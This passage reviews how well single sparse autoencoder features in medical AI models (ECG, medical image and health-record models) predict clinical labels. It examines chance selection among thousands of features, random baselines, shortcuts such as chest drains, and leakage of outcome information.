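Studies of medical images mostly test a handful of features together. Wesp and colleagues used 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two image models: BiomedParse, which learned from biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model. They reserved all scans from three institutions for testing. On anatomical labels, classifiers using the full activations reached an AUROC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Ten features recovered 87.8% of that AUROC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These shares fall to about 73% and 61% after subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each AUROC. The unadjusted percentages are inflated, since even their control model with random weights would score up to 72%.

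DINOv3 had cleaner features than BiomedParse, although BiomedParse concentrated more predictive information in ten features. Wesp and colleagues also scored features on whether the ten images that activate each one most show the same few organs. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, DINOv3 scored 0.356 to 0.714 and BiomedParse 0.036 to 0.394. A dictionary can evidently have many features that are easy to name and still need more features than another dictionary to predict a given label.

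*Mammo-SAE* reaches a similar result for mammograms without fitting a probe. The method averages each feature over all image patches, separately for images with and without a finding, and keeps the features with the highest averages in either group. It sets the others to zero, rebuilds the activation and passes it to the model's own classifier. Keeping about ten features nearly restores the original AUROC in several cases. When all features are kept, the fine-tuned models reach an AUROC of 0.979 for suspicious calcifications and 0.855 for masses on the rebuilt activations.

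The way features are selected limits what this result shows about single features. The method takes the top ten features from each group, so a set labelled "ten" can contain up to twenty. It also ranks features by how active they are, not by how well they distinguish the groups. One of the highest-ranked features for calcifications fires on background in images with and without the finding, although other highly ranked features overlap with the regions radiologists marked. The experiment shows that a small set of features is enough for this classifier, but any one of them may have nothing to do with calcifications.

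### Whether the best feature beats the best neuron

Duan and colleagues found that single features clearly outperformed single neurons. At the last layer, the best feature averaged 0.88 on the 16 diagnoses and the best neuron 0.78. For abnormal intervals, such as a wide QRS, the averages were 0.90 and 0.83. The advantage depends on depth. At the first layer, the paper's figures for the 16 diagnoses average 0.726 for features and 0.736 for neurons, although the paper describes features as ahead at every layer. Features also outperformed neurons when the researchers applied the same autoencoders to PTB-XL, a German collection of ECGs with diagnoses from cardiologists, where the best feature averaged 0.825 and the best neuron 0.720.

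A second study, which shares two researchers with the first, got the opposite result. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan compares six ECG models, including the one from the first study, on 49 continuous measurements from PTB-XL, such as heart rate and QRS duration. The benchmark picks the best neuron and the best feature for each measurement on training recordings, then reports how well each correlates with the measurement in other patients. The best neuron had a stronger correlation than the best feature in all six models. The average correlation was 0.301 for neurons and 0.266 for features in the ECG model that both studies use, and 0.421 and 0.342 in ECG-JEPA, the model with the strongest single units.

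The studies use the same ECG model and the same collection of recordings, so the conflict probably comes from how they build, pool and choose the features. Differences in the labels don't seem to explain it. A feature that activates for a diagnosis may track heart rate poorly, but Duan and colleagues also tested 49 automated measurements on PTB-XL, and the best feature still beat the best neuron at every layer.

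The first study encodes each tenth of a second separately and then takes each feature's maximum. The benchmark appears to pool each recording into one vector before encoding it, since it counts active features by recording. Pooling first can erase a feature for something brief or confined to one lead, as with averaged discharge notes. It also leaves much less training data, 15,149 recordings instead of about nine million pieces.

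The two studies also score continuous measurements differently. The benchmark uses Pearson correlation, which is highest when a unit rises in proportion to the measurement, and a feature that is zero for most recordings can't rise that way. The first study uses rank correlation, which is lowered less when a feature is zero over part of the range and then rises steeply.

The number of candidates could also matter. Duan and colleagues use the test recordings to choose the best of roughly 6,500 live features and the best of 768 neurons, so the features have more chances to score well by luck. With about 15,000 recordings, luck probably explains little of a gap of 0.10. A larger collection may also contain better directions because it covers more of the space, even if training has not improved them.

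Duan tested this second possibility with dictionaries of 6,144 random directions. In every model, their average correlation was 0.034 to 0.088 lower than that of the trained features, and the 768 neurons scored higher than both. Extra candidates did not help trained dictionaries either, at least when the benchmark was repeated on ECGs from the Boston hospital with seven measurements. Dictionaries of 768 features averaged 0.299 and dictionaries of 24,576 averaged 0.283.

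The number of candidates has a more direct effect when a study counts good units instead of scoring the best one. *MedSAE* compares the 512 neurons of a chest X-ray model with the 8,192 features of an autoencoder. A second AI model described what the images that activate each unit have in common, then used the description to pick out activating images from a balanced set. Accuracy was above 70% for 21 different descriptions among the features and only two among the neurons. These counts are 0.26% of the features and 0.39% of the neurons, although the true share for features may be higher because the count of 21 leaves out duplicate descriptions. Still, the larger number of features could by itself account for most of the difference between the counts.

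*MedSAE* also measures how narrowly each unit's correlations focus on a few of 14 X-ray labels. For unit $i$ and label $j$ with correlation $\rho_{ij}$, it computes

$$p_{ij}=\frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k|\rho_{ik}|},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

The entropy $H_i$ is zero if a unit correlates with only one label and about 3.8 if it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for features and 2.38 for neurons. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even spread over $2^H$ labels, so the improvement over neurons is from about 5.2 labels to 4.8. The measure also ignores how strong the correlations are, because it divides them by their sum. A feature whose only correlation is 0.02 would get a perfect score but be useless as a one-feature probe.

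### Probes on all the features

In the main ECG study, a probe on all 8,192 features averaged 0.946 on the 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.929 for the dense probe. The features add no information about a patient beyond what the activations contain, but the sparsity rule and the maximum are nonlinear, so they can expose patterns that a dense probe misses.

Part of the gain may come from the difference in pooling between the two probes, as Duan and colleagues' results for single diagnoses suggest. The gain was largest for inferior infarcts (0.047), anterior infarcts (0.042), left-axis deviation (0.035) and premature ventricular beats (0.031). A premature beat occupies little of the recording, and an infarct shows up in particular leads, so averaging over all leads and times dilutes the evidence. The gain was only 0.001 for atrial fibrillation and a slow heartbeat, which affect the whole recording.

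Pooling would produce this pattern, but a dictionary with separate features for separate leads would produce a similar one. A probe on averaged features would help distinguish the two explanations. If that probe had no advantage over the dense probe, the autoencoder would account for little of the original advantage.

The benchmark shows no such gain. There, Duan predicts each measurement with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. For the ECG model from the first study, the correlation with the measured values rises as the regression gets more features to work with:

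| What the prediction uses | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.266 |
| Best neuron | 0.301 |
| 4 features | 0.341 |
| 16 features | 0.410 |
| All 6,144 features | 0.536 |
| Full activation | 0.651 |

Both explanations for a weak best feature apply here. Using all the features instead of one doubles the correlation, so most measurements are spread over many features. All the features together still give a lower correlation than the full activation, so the autoencoder has also lost some information, or at least made it harder for a linear method to read. In the other five models, all features together reached 85 to 89% of the correlation for the full activation. The autoencoders' reconstructions typically accounted for around 95% of the variance in the activations, so the missing few per cent evidently contained a good deal of clinical information.

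Results on ordinary text are consistent with the benchmark. Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions in which readable features ought to help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. For each dataset, they used validation scores to pick the best method, first from a set of standard classifiers and then from the same set plus feature probes. Adding the probes brought no consistent improvement, although they beat the standard classifiers on some datasets.

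This contradicts the medical results less than it seems to. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether features make better classifiers, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked whether one feature comes close to a dense probe. A feature that scores 0.88 when a dense probe scores 0.93 is a worse classifier but still a strong predictor. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also say they expect no advantage over a dense probe in plain classification. They use features because a person can name one and follow it from word to word. The gain from 0.929 to 0.946 for ECGs does conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues' findings, but the difference in pooling is reason enough for caution. In health records, the advantage of features over dense probes disappeared once the time windows excluded traces of the outcome.

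When a single feature predicts a clinical label poorly, the autoencoder may have failed to isolate the concept, or the label may not match a category the medical model uses. Clinical data cannot show which, because nobody knows the model's categories. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating activations from predefined features, so every label matches a true feature exactly. The best autoencoder reached a probing F1 of about 0.88, while a dense probe reached 0.974. Badly chosen labels can't explain this gap. The autoencoders failed to isolate some features that were present and that a linear method could read. F1 and AUROC are different scales, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to the clinical studies. But the result makes a low score for a single feature weak evidence that a medical model lacks a concept.

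### How broad the labels are

The high scores for discharge notes are for whole ICD chapters, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare to hospital departments. They chose such broad labels because individual codes are extremely fine-grained, a model may not represent the distinctions between them at all, and autoencoders tend to handle narrow concepts less reliably. But a feature for a chapter may miss the differences between the diseases in it.

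AUROC does little to expose this. Suppose that 1,000 of 9,000 notes are circulatory and that 300 of these are about heart failure. A feature separates circulatory notes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90 but cannot tell one circulatory disease from another. If a researcher tests it as a heart failure feature, the 8,700 negatives consist of 8,000 notes from other chapters and 700 other circulatory notes, and its AUROC is

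$$\frac{8000\times0.90+700\times0.50}{8700}\approx0.87$$

The feature would look like a good detector of heart failure but would be no better than chance at distinguishing heart failure from a heart attack.

Broad labels may also be easy to predict from vocabulary alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the best feature separated chapters almost as well at the earliest layers as at later ones, whereas in the ECG model the best feature's average rose from 0.73 at the first layer to 0.88 at the last. The early layers of a language model have done little to combine words, so the average of their activations over a note probably resembles a word count. Words such as "stent" and "fracture" would help a lot to identify a chapter.

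Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested for this by giving the models only the name of a diagnosis. In the Qwen models, between 2.0 and 2.7 of a chapter's ten best features fired, compared with all ten on full notes. They take this to mean that the features respond to the clinical story and not to isolated terms. The test is not decisive, because a three-word diagnosis also contains far less vocabulary than a discharge note, so features for individual words would show the same drop. More tellingly, no more than 0.6 of the ten fired on average for notes from the neighbouring chapter, so the features distinguish between chapters rather than responding to any medical text.

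A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a label is named correctly. In the appendix of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the ICD-9 chapter names and code ranges don't match from the seventh chapter on. For example, codes 460–519 are listed as circulatory diseases, but they are for respiratory diseases. The mistake may well be confined to the list. If the labels had followed it, though, every "circulatory feature" would have been a respiratory one, with the same AUROC.

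The labels in the image study by Wesp and colleagues are broad in another way, because they concern normal anatomy and the scans exclude disease. Telling a slice through the liver from one through the lungs is much easier than finding a tumour in either, so the result for ten features provides little evidence about diagnosis.

An ECG label such as bundle branch block describes the shape of the trace that the model receives. Heart failure is a broader condition that doctors diagnose from symptoms, blood tests and imaging, and no single sign in a note or recording defines it. An AUROC of 0.98 for a feature that detects bundle branch block is therefore a poor guide to how well any feature will detect heart failure.

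## Chance and the choice of the best feature

A researcher who reports the best feature for a diagnosis has usually tried thousands of others. The highest of thousands of scores will be above 0.5 by chance, even if no feature is related to the diagnosis. How far above 0.5 it is depends mainly on the number of patients who have the diagnosis.

### The best of thousands of unrelated features

If a feature is unrelated to the label, every ordering of the positive and negative patients is equally likely. Its AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

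$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of positive patients and $n_0$ the number of negative ones. With 50 positive and 950 negative notes, this gives

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{1001}{12\times 50\times 950}}\approx 0.042$$

A single unrelated feature will therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. But the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.95 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16,384 unrelated features thus scores about 0.5 + 3.95 × 0.042 ≈ 0.67, which a researcher could mistake for a weak but real sign of the disease.

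The best score expected by chance rises slowly with the size of the dictionary. The best of 100 unrelated features would score about 0.60, the best of 1,000 about 0.63 and the best of a million about 0.70. The number of positive patients, $n_1$, matters much more. When negatives far outnumber positives, the standard deviation of an unrelated feature's score is close to $1/\sqrt{12n_1}$, so adding more negatives barely reduces it.

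The calculation assumes that AUROCs follow a normal distribution, that features and patients are independent, and that ties are rare. All of these assumptions can fail in clinical data:

- **Ties.** A sparse feature is zero for most patients, and ties pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose each feature is simply on or off and fires on 50 of the 1,000 notes. By chance it should catch 2.5 of the 50 positives. The luckiest of 16,384 such features typically catches 10, for an AUROC of about 0.58 instead of 0.67.
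- **Related features.** Near-copies of a feature don't give the search new chances. If 16,384 features behave like 1,000 independent ones, the best scores about 0.63.
- **Very few positives.** With three positive notes, the formula would put the best feature above 1, which is impossible. Counting the orderings directly puts it at about 0.98. A search for a rare disease on three patients will almost always turn up an excellent "detector".
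- **Several notes per patient.** If the 50 positive notes come from ten patients with five nearly identical notes each, and the negative notes are grouped the same way, there are only ten independent positives. The best unrelated feature then scores about 0.84.

Chance affects scores much less in large test sets. With 150 positives among 15,000 recordings, an unrelated feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.024. If a researcher searches 8,192 features and counts associations in either direction, the best unrelated one reaches about 0.59. A score of 0.88 would be 16 standard deviations above 0.5, so selecting the best feature cannot explain it.

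Chance is unlikely to explain the high scores in the ECG study by Duan and colleagues, who choose each best feature and score it on the same test recordings. The paper calls these recordings "held-out", but only in the sense that the autoencoder was not trained on them. The rarest of the 16 diagnoses, a lowered ST segment (the stretch of the trace just after the main spike), should have about 195 positives in the test set. Chance would give a best score of about 0.58 for this diagnosis, while the best feature scored 0.82.

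The paper's confidence intervals don't account for selection. Duan and colleagues pick the best feature first, then resample patients 1,000 times to see how much that feature's AUROC varies. To include selection, they would have to repeat the search in every resample. Their noise control, which stays near 0.5, doesn't account for selection either, because it takes each noise unit's best score over a list of clinical concepts. The search takes each concept's best score over thousands of features, so there are many more opportunities for a high score to occur by chance.

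### Choosing on some patients and scoring on others

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one set of patients and compute its score on another. An unrelated feature that got 0.67 by luck will then score about 0.5, give or take 0.04 if the second set is as large as the first. The researcher has to use only the first set for every choice that depends on the labels, including the layer, the pooling rule and the direction of the association. If the researcher replaces an AUROC below 0.5 on the second set with one minus its value, even a single unrelated feature will average 0.53.

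Splitting by patient matters here too. A feature that happens to be high in a few positive patients will also be high in their other notes. If notes were split at random, the same patients could appear in both sets, and a feature that did well by chance in the first could do well in the second for the same reason.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report how much their search gained from selection. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the best features scored 0.886 on the notes used to choose them and 0.881 on the others. When the researchers kept all of a patient's notes on the same side, the scores were 0.885 and 0.877. The paper puts the difference below 0.009 in every case. (Its text also says that the difference was negative for four of the five Qwen models, though the three values it lists are all positive.)

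Such small differences are expected when a real association exists. A feature with a true AUROC of 0.88 is unlikely to be outscored by unrelated features that reach 0.6 or 0.7 by chance. Chance then affects only the choice between features whose true scores are nearly equal, and picking the wrong one makes little difference. Selection distorts results most in studies with few positives and modest scores.

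An outside dataset is an even better test, provided that the researcher doesn't search it for a new best feature. Duan and colleagues apply their autoencoder unchanged to the German recordings, but they appear to search for the best feature again there. A stricter test would take the feature chosen for a condition such as atrial fibrillation on the Boston recordings and score that same feature on the German ones.

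### Shuffled labels and corrections for many tests

With too few patients to divide, a researcher can measure luck directly by shuffling the labels. The procedure is to reassign the labels to patients at random, search the whole dictionary again, record the best AUROC, and repeat this perhaps 999 times. If $r$ of the $B$ shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+r}{1+B}$$

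Shuffling the labels and rescoring every feature accounts for ties and related features automatically, because the features themselves stay the same. It also takes little compute, since the AUROC of a single feature requires no fitting. The common mistake is to rescore only the winning feature, which measures how well one feature does by chance, although the real search had thousands of candidates. If patients have several notes each, the shuffle must also move each patient's labels together.

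As a control for their steering experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues shuffle the chapter labels and rerun the whole construction of a concept center, so that each "chapter" is an arbitrary group of notes. They also use shuffling to test whether directions found in discharge notes still separate chapters in questions written by patients. In all five Qwen models, the p-value is below 1 in 2,000, based on 2,000 shuffles. The directions were fixed before this test, so the shuffles did not have to repeat a search for them.

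A researcher can also account for the number of tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features. With 16,384 features, each one needs a p-value of about 3 in a million or less. In the example with 50 positives and 950 negatives, this requires an AUROC of at least about 0.69. The correction is stricter than necessary when features resemble each other.

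Studies that count features need a different correction. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders*, the intensive-care study, reports 385 features out of 479 with a significant association with death. At a 5% threshold, about 24 of 479 unrelated features would pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of such false discoveries among the features that pass. It sorts the p-values of $m$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

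$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it with $q=0.05$ to the roughly 1,500 combinations of layer and strength that they tried for steering each model. They were right to include the combinations they did not end up using, since those were also chances for luck.

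None of these corrections measures how strong an association is. With 8,192 features and 15,000 recordings, 1,500 of them positive, an AUROC of 0.54 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction but would be almost useless for identifying patients.

### Control tasks

A related worry is that the probe itself may learn the task, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*, proposed a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task, its accuracy on the real one is poor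 evidence that the model represents the property.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite this work for their shuffled labels, but shuffling differs from a control task. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a flexible probe can learn the labels and apply them to new text. Shuffling labels across notes leaves no rule to learn, so no probe can predict the labels of new notes better than chance.

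A probe with one weight and one intercept can hardly memorize anything. If 1,000 patients all have different values of a feature, a threshold can produce only 2,000 of the $2^{1000}$ possible divisions into positive and negative, even when either side can be labeled positive. A dense probe with 768 weights can reproduce almost any division of 1,000 patients perfectly, including a random one, so Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorization is serious for dense probes.

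Searching for the best feature makes the one-feature probe a little more flexible. Specifying one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, the same as recording 14 coin tosses. Specifying five takes about 63 bits, before counting their weights, so the risk of a good result by chance grows with the number of features in the probe.

A clinical control task could pick 20 drug names at random and label a note positive if it mentions any of them. A dense probe might learn this rule from enough notes, but a one-feature probe should do badly, because a dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for that set of drugs. One-feature probes are therefore probably about as selective as a probe can be on this test, and any misleading result has to come from the search for the best feature or from the dictionary.

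### Dictionaries with random directions

Held-out patients and shuffled labels guard against chance associations in the sample of patients, but not against a dictionary direction that aligns with a diagnosis by chance. If a model's activations contain information about a diagnosis, a random direction will usually pick up a little of it, and the best of thousands may pick up a lot. That association will hold up on new patients, even though the dictionary has not isolated the diagnosis.

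How well a random direction separates positive from negative patients depends on how the activations vary. Suppose a dense probe has an AUROC of 0.93 and the two groups form bell-shaped clouds in a space of 768 dimensions. If the activations vary equally in all 768 directions, the best of 8,192 random directions has an AUROC of about 0.58. If nearly all of the variation lies in 50 directions, including the one that separates the patients, the best random direction has an AUROC of about 0.77. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random dictionary can be a strong baseline.

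Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two general language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three handicapped autoencoders:

- The **frozen decoder** has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets the directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points.
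- The **frozen encoder** has random weights that decide what each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They then probed for professions, product reviews and their sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each concept, they took the one feature whose average differed most between positive and negative examples. The scores are accuracies averaged over three training runs, and guessing gives 0.5. Where a baseline had two kinds of random starting weights, the table shows the better result.

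| Model and layer | Type of autoencoder | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.701 |
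| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.768 | 0.682 |

(BatchTopK fixes the number of active features on average over a batch, as in the ECG study. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold.)

In Korznikov and colleagues' probing comparisons, the fully trained autoencoder had a higher average than the baselines in all 30 cases, and the lead was statistically significant in 21. With only three runs per setting, the other nine are weak evidence that there is no difference. Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong for probing. But the best baseline in each row keeps between 75% and 99% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, so most of a one-feature score can come from a dictionary whose directions are random or nearly random.

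The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for one-feature probes because these probes use the values that the encoder computes, not the decoder's directions. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still learns when its features should fire, so it is not a fully untrained baseline. Full training raises accuracy by 0.05 to 0.12 over the frozen random encoder, which still keeps 61% to 80% of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing.

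Korznikov and colleagues blame the size of the dictionaries because, among 73,728 or 131,072 features, some will match a concept by chance. This explanation fits the ECG measurement results in *ECG-InterpBench*, where random directions scored well above zero, though lower than trained features.

Inspecting what a feature responds to doesn't reliably show whether its dictionary is random. A second language model wrote descriptions of features and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK features and 0.88 for the soft-frozen ones. One feature from a handicapped autoencoder was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which sounds like the kind of feature interpretability researchers hope to find. Random encoders did much worse on this test, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

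The same paper tests recovery directly on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were common and others rare, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. If this result holds for medical models, features for rare diseases are the most likely to be missing. Whether it holds is uncertain because the artificial features occurred independently of each other.

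Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new autoencoder, on the same data, and reporting the gap on each measure. A clinical study could do the same and report the best random feature next to the best trained one. It should also use several trained dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that training runs of one large autoencoder shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random start.

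### Models with random weights

The other version of this control randomizes the medical model and trains the autoencoder normally. If features from the random model predict the diagnosis as well as those from the trained model, the information was easy to get from the input, and the medical model's training contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders fitted to trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the two groups of autoencoders got similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions predicted where features fire. A further control kept the trained model but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.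 The description scores then fell to about chance, so the measure does not give high scores to every set of activations.

In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compares features from randomized and trained language models and finds little similarity. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and that a random network may preserve this structure.

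They also cite two earlier studies, one of very small language models and one of chess models, in which trained models clearly did better than random ones. They suspect that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare on the board. Wesp and colleagues also found that their random model classified anatomy in medical images far worse than the trained ones did.

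This control matters most for discharge notes, because vocabulary alone may predict such broad chapters. Heap and colleagues did not test whether features predict labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the labels or the direction in their steering controls, but always kept the trained model. Running their search on a language model with random weights would show how much of the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 comes from vocabulary.

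## Features that predict the label without tracking the disease

A feature's score can stay high on new patients and exceed the score from every search on shuffled labels, yet the feature may respond to something other than the disease. Sick people receive treatment, stay on particular wards and accumulate paperwork, all of which affects the data. A property that correlates with the label in this way is called a shortcut, and a feature that tracks a shortcut will predict the label wherever that correlation holds.

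### The chest drain

The best-known case is pneumothorax. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest films:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No pneumothorax | 40 | 760 | 800 |

A feature that responds only to drains fires on 80% of the positive films and 5% of the negative ones, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875. It never fires on the 800 films without a drain and always fires on the 200 films with one. Within each group, every positive film therefore ties with every negative film, and the AUROC is 0.5.

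The overall score is high because a drain detector ranks most pairs of a positive and a negative film correctly without any information about the lungs. In 121,600 of the 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs (76%), the pneumothorax film has a drain and the other film has none. Only 23% of the pairs compare two films with drains or two without.

A feature that fires on 80% of pneumothorax films and 5% of the others, whether or not there is a drain, scores 0.875 both overall and in each group. Researchers cannot distinguish this feature from the drain detector by overall AUROC, so they have to score it within strata, groups of patients who are alike in the suspected shortcut. Scores within strata are less precise. With only 40 positives among the films without drains, the score of an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of about 0.047 there, twice the figure for the full set.

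The problem predates sparse autoencoders. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported that most of the X-rays in its pneumothorax class contained a drain, and that performance on those without one was far worse than the overall result suggested. A detector would be most useful for the cases without a drain, because patients with one are already being treated. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) linked drains to a gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect pneumothorax. The gap was significant with the original distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap, which is reasonable, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap has gone.

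Both studies tested whole classifiers, so they show that the shortcut exists in the data and that models can learn it, but not that any particular sparse feature tracks it.

Stratifying the results does not correct wrong labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a widely used X-ray collection took its labels from radiology reports, and that an earlier audit had found positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded in such an image, the label is wrong, and a drain detector is scored as correct for matching it. The study therefore repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel.

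### Treatments, patients and paperwork

Health records also contain traces of treatment. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a feature in their model of coded records that responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the usual sedatives for patients on ventilators. It would probably predict respiratory failure well, but it would miss patients not yet on a ventilator. Another feature responds mainly to a high white blood cell count, but also to antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It partly tracks doctors' response to a suspected infection, though a researcher might well call it a sepsis feature.

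Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the label. Duan and colleagues found an ECG feature that fires on the sharp spike a pacemaker produces before each heartbeat. That spike is the right evidence for the label "paced rhythm". The same feature would presumably also predict the conduction faults that doctors treat with pacemakers, but it would miss every patient who has such a fault and still needs a pacemaker.

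Patient demographics can also predict the label, because most diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Suppose half of the patients are over 70, and a disease affects 15% of them and 5% of the rest. Three quarters of the positives are then over 70, compared with 47% of the negatives, so a feature that only separates patients over 70 from the rest has an AUROC of 0.64 for the disease. The best single feature for age in the ECG model had an AUROC of 0.83. An age feature will seldom reach an AUROC of 0.9 for a disease by itself, but a feature that mixes age with a weak sign of the disease can have a much higher AUROC than the sign alone.

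A feature can also predict the label by identifying the hospital or its equipment. If a dataset combines data from a specialist centre and a general hospital, a feature for the centre's scanner will predict the diseases the centre treats. Coding habits affect the label itself. If coders at one hospital add a malnutrition code whenever a dietitian has seen the patient, a feature for dietitians' notes will predict the code, even in well-nourished patients.

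In free text, a feature may predict the label by responding to a single word. A feature for the word "pneumothorax", for example, will predict the diagnosis quite well even if it also fires on notes that rule the condition out.

### Leakage in a health-record model

Leakage is information that is in the input only because the outcome has already occurred or been recorded. To measure how much leakage can affect a score, Sainsbury and colleagues used a probe on the average values of all 3,072 features to predict death, first from complete records and then from records cut off early. The cut-off for hospital stays was 48 hours. For INSPECT, a dataset of outpatients, they used one year of records to predict death within a three-year window.

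A dense probe and a probe on token counts served as comparisons. Token counts record how often each kind of event occurs and require no medical model.

| Records | All sparse features | Dense probe | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU (208 hospitals), full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
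| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The sparse features predict the label almost perfectly on full stays. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute this to events near the end of a stay, such as orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory values of a dying patient. The cause may be even simpler. They mention removing the token that records a death, but only when describing the token counts. If that token remained in the sequences behind the other two probes, a feature could predict the label by responding to it.

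At 48 hours, the sparse features fall behind token counts, which only count events, on MIMIC-IV. The AUROC of the sparse features drops by 0.161, compared with 0.081 for token counts and 0.061 for the dense probe. The sparse features also have a lower AUROC than token counts on INSPECT, though that comparison is based on 41 deaths. On eICU, they stay ahead of token counts and close to the dense probe.

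The steep fall is likely because sparse features are good at isolating single events, such as an order for comfort care. If so, the property that makes these features readable also makes them sensitive to leaks. One-feature probes are even more vulnerable, because a search for the best predictor of death needs to find only one feature that responds to such an order. The study doesn't test one-feature probes directly, since its probe uses all the features together.

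Some of the drop comes from losing real information about the disease. If a patient's kidneys fail on the fifth day, a record cut off at 48 hours omits the failure. The cutoff also leaves some leakage in place. If a patient dies at 30 hours, the record still includes the final orders. A stricter test would exclude patients who died before the cutoff or shortly after it.

The paper also reports that, on full records, sparse features predict death better than dense probes but predict length of stay worse. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the two representations suit different tasks, but they acknowledge that the advantage for death does not extend to the safer windows. Leakage could therefore explain that advantage.

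### Features that respond to one token

Some features in a health-record model do little more than detect one type of token, such as a laboratory result in a particular range. Sainsbury and colleagues counted how many token types each feature responds to in the INSPECT data. At the model's input, the first layer they examined, 45.7% of features respond to a single type. At layer 6, only 0.5% do, and the average feature responds to about 30 types.

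A single-token feature can predict a label perfectly for a trivial reason. If the label is a sepsis diagnosis and the record already contains the sepsis code as a token, the feature for that token has an AUROC of 1, which shows only that the code was in the record.

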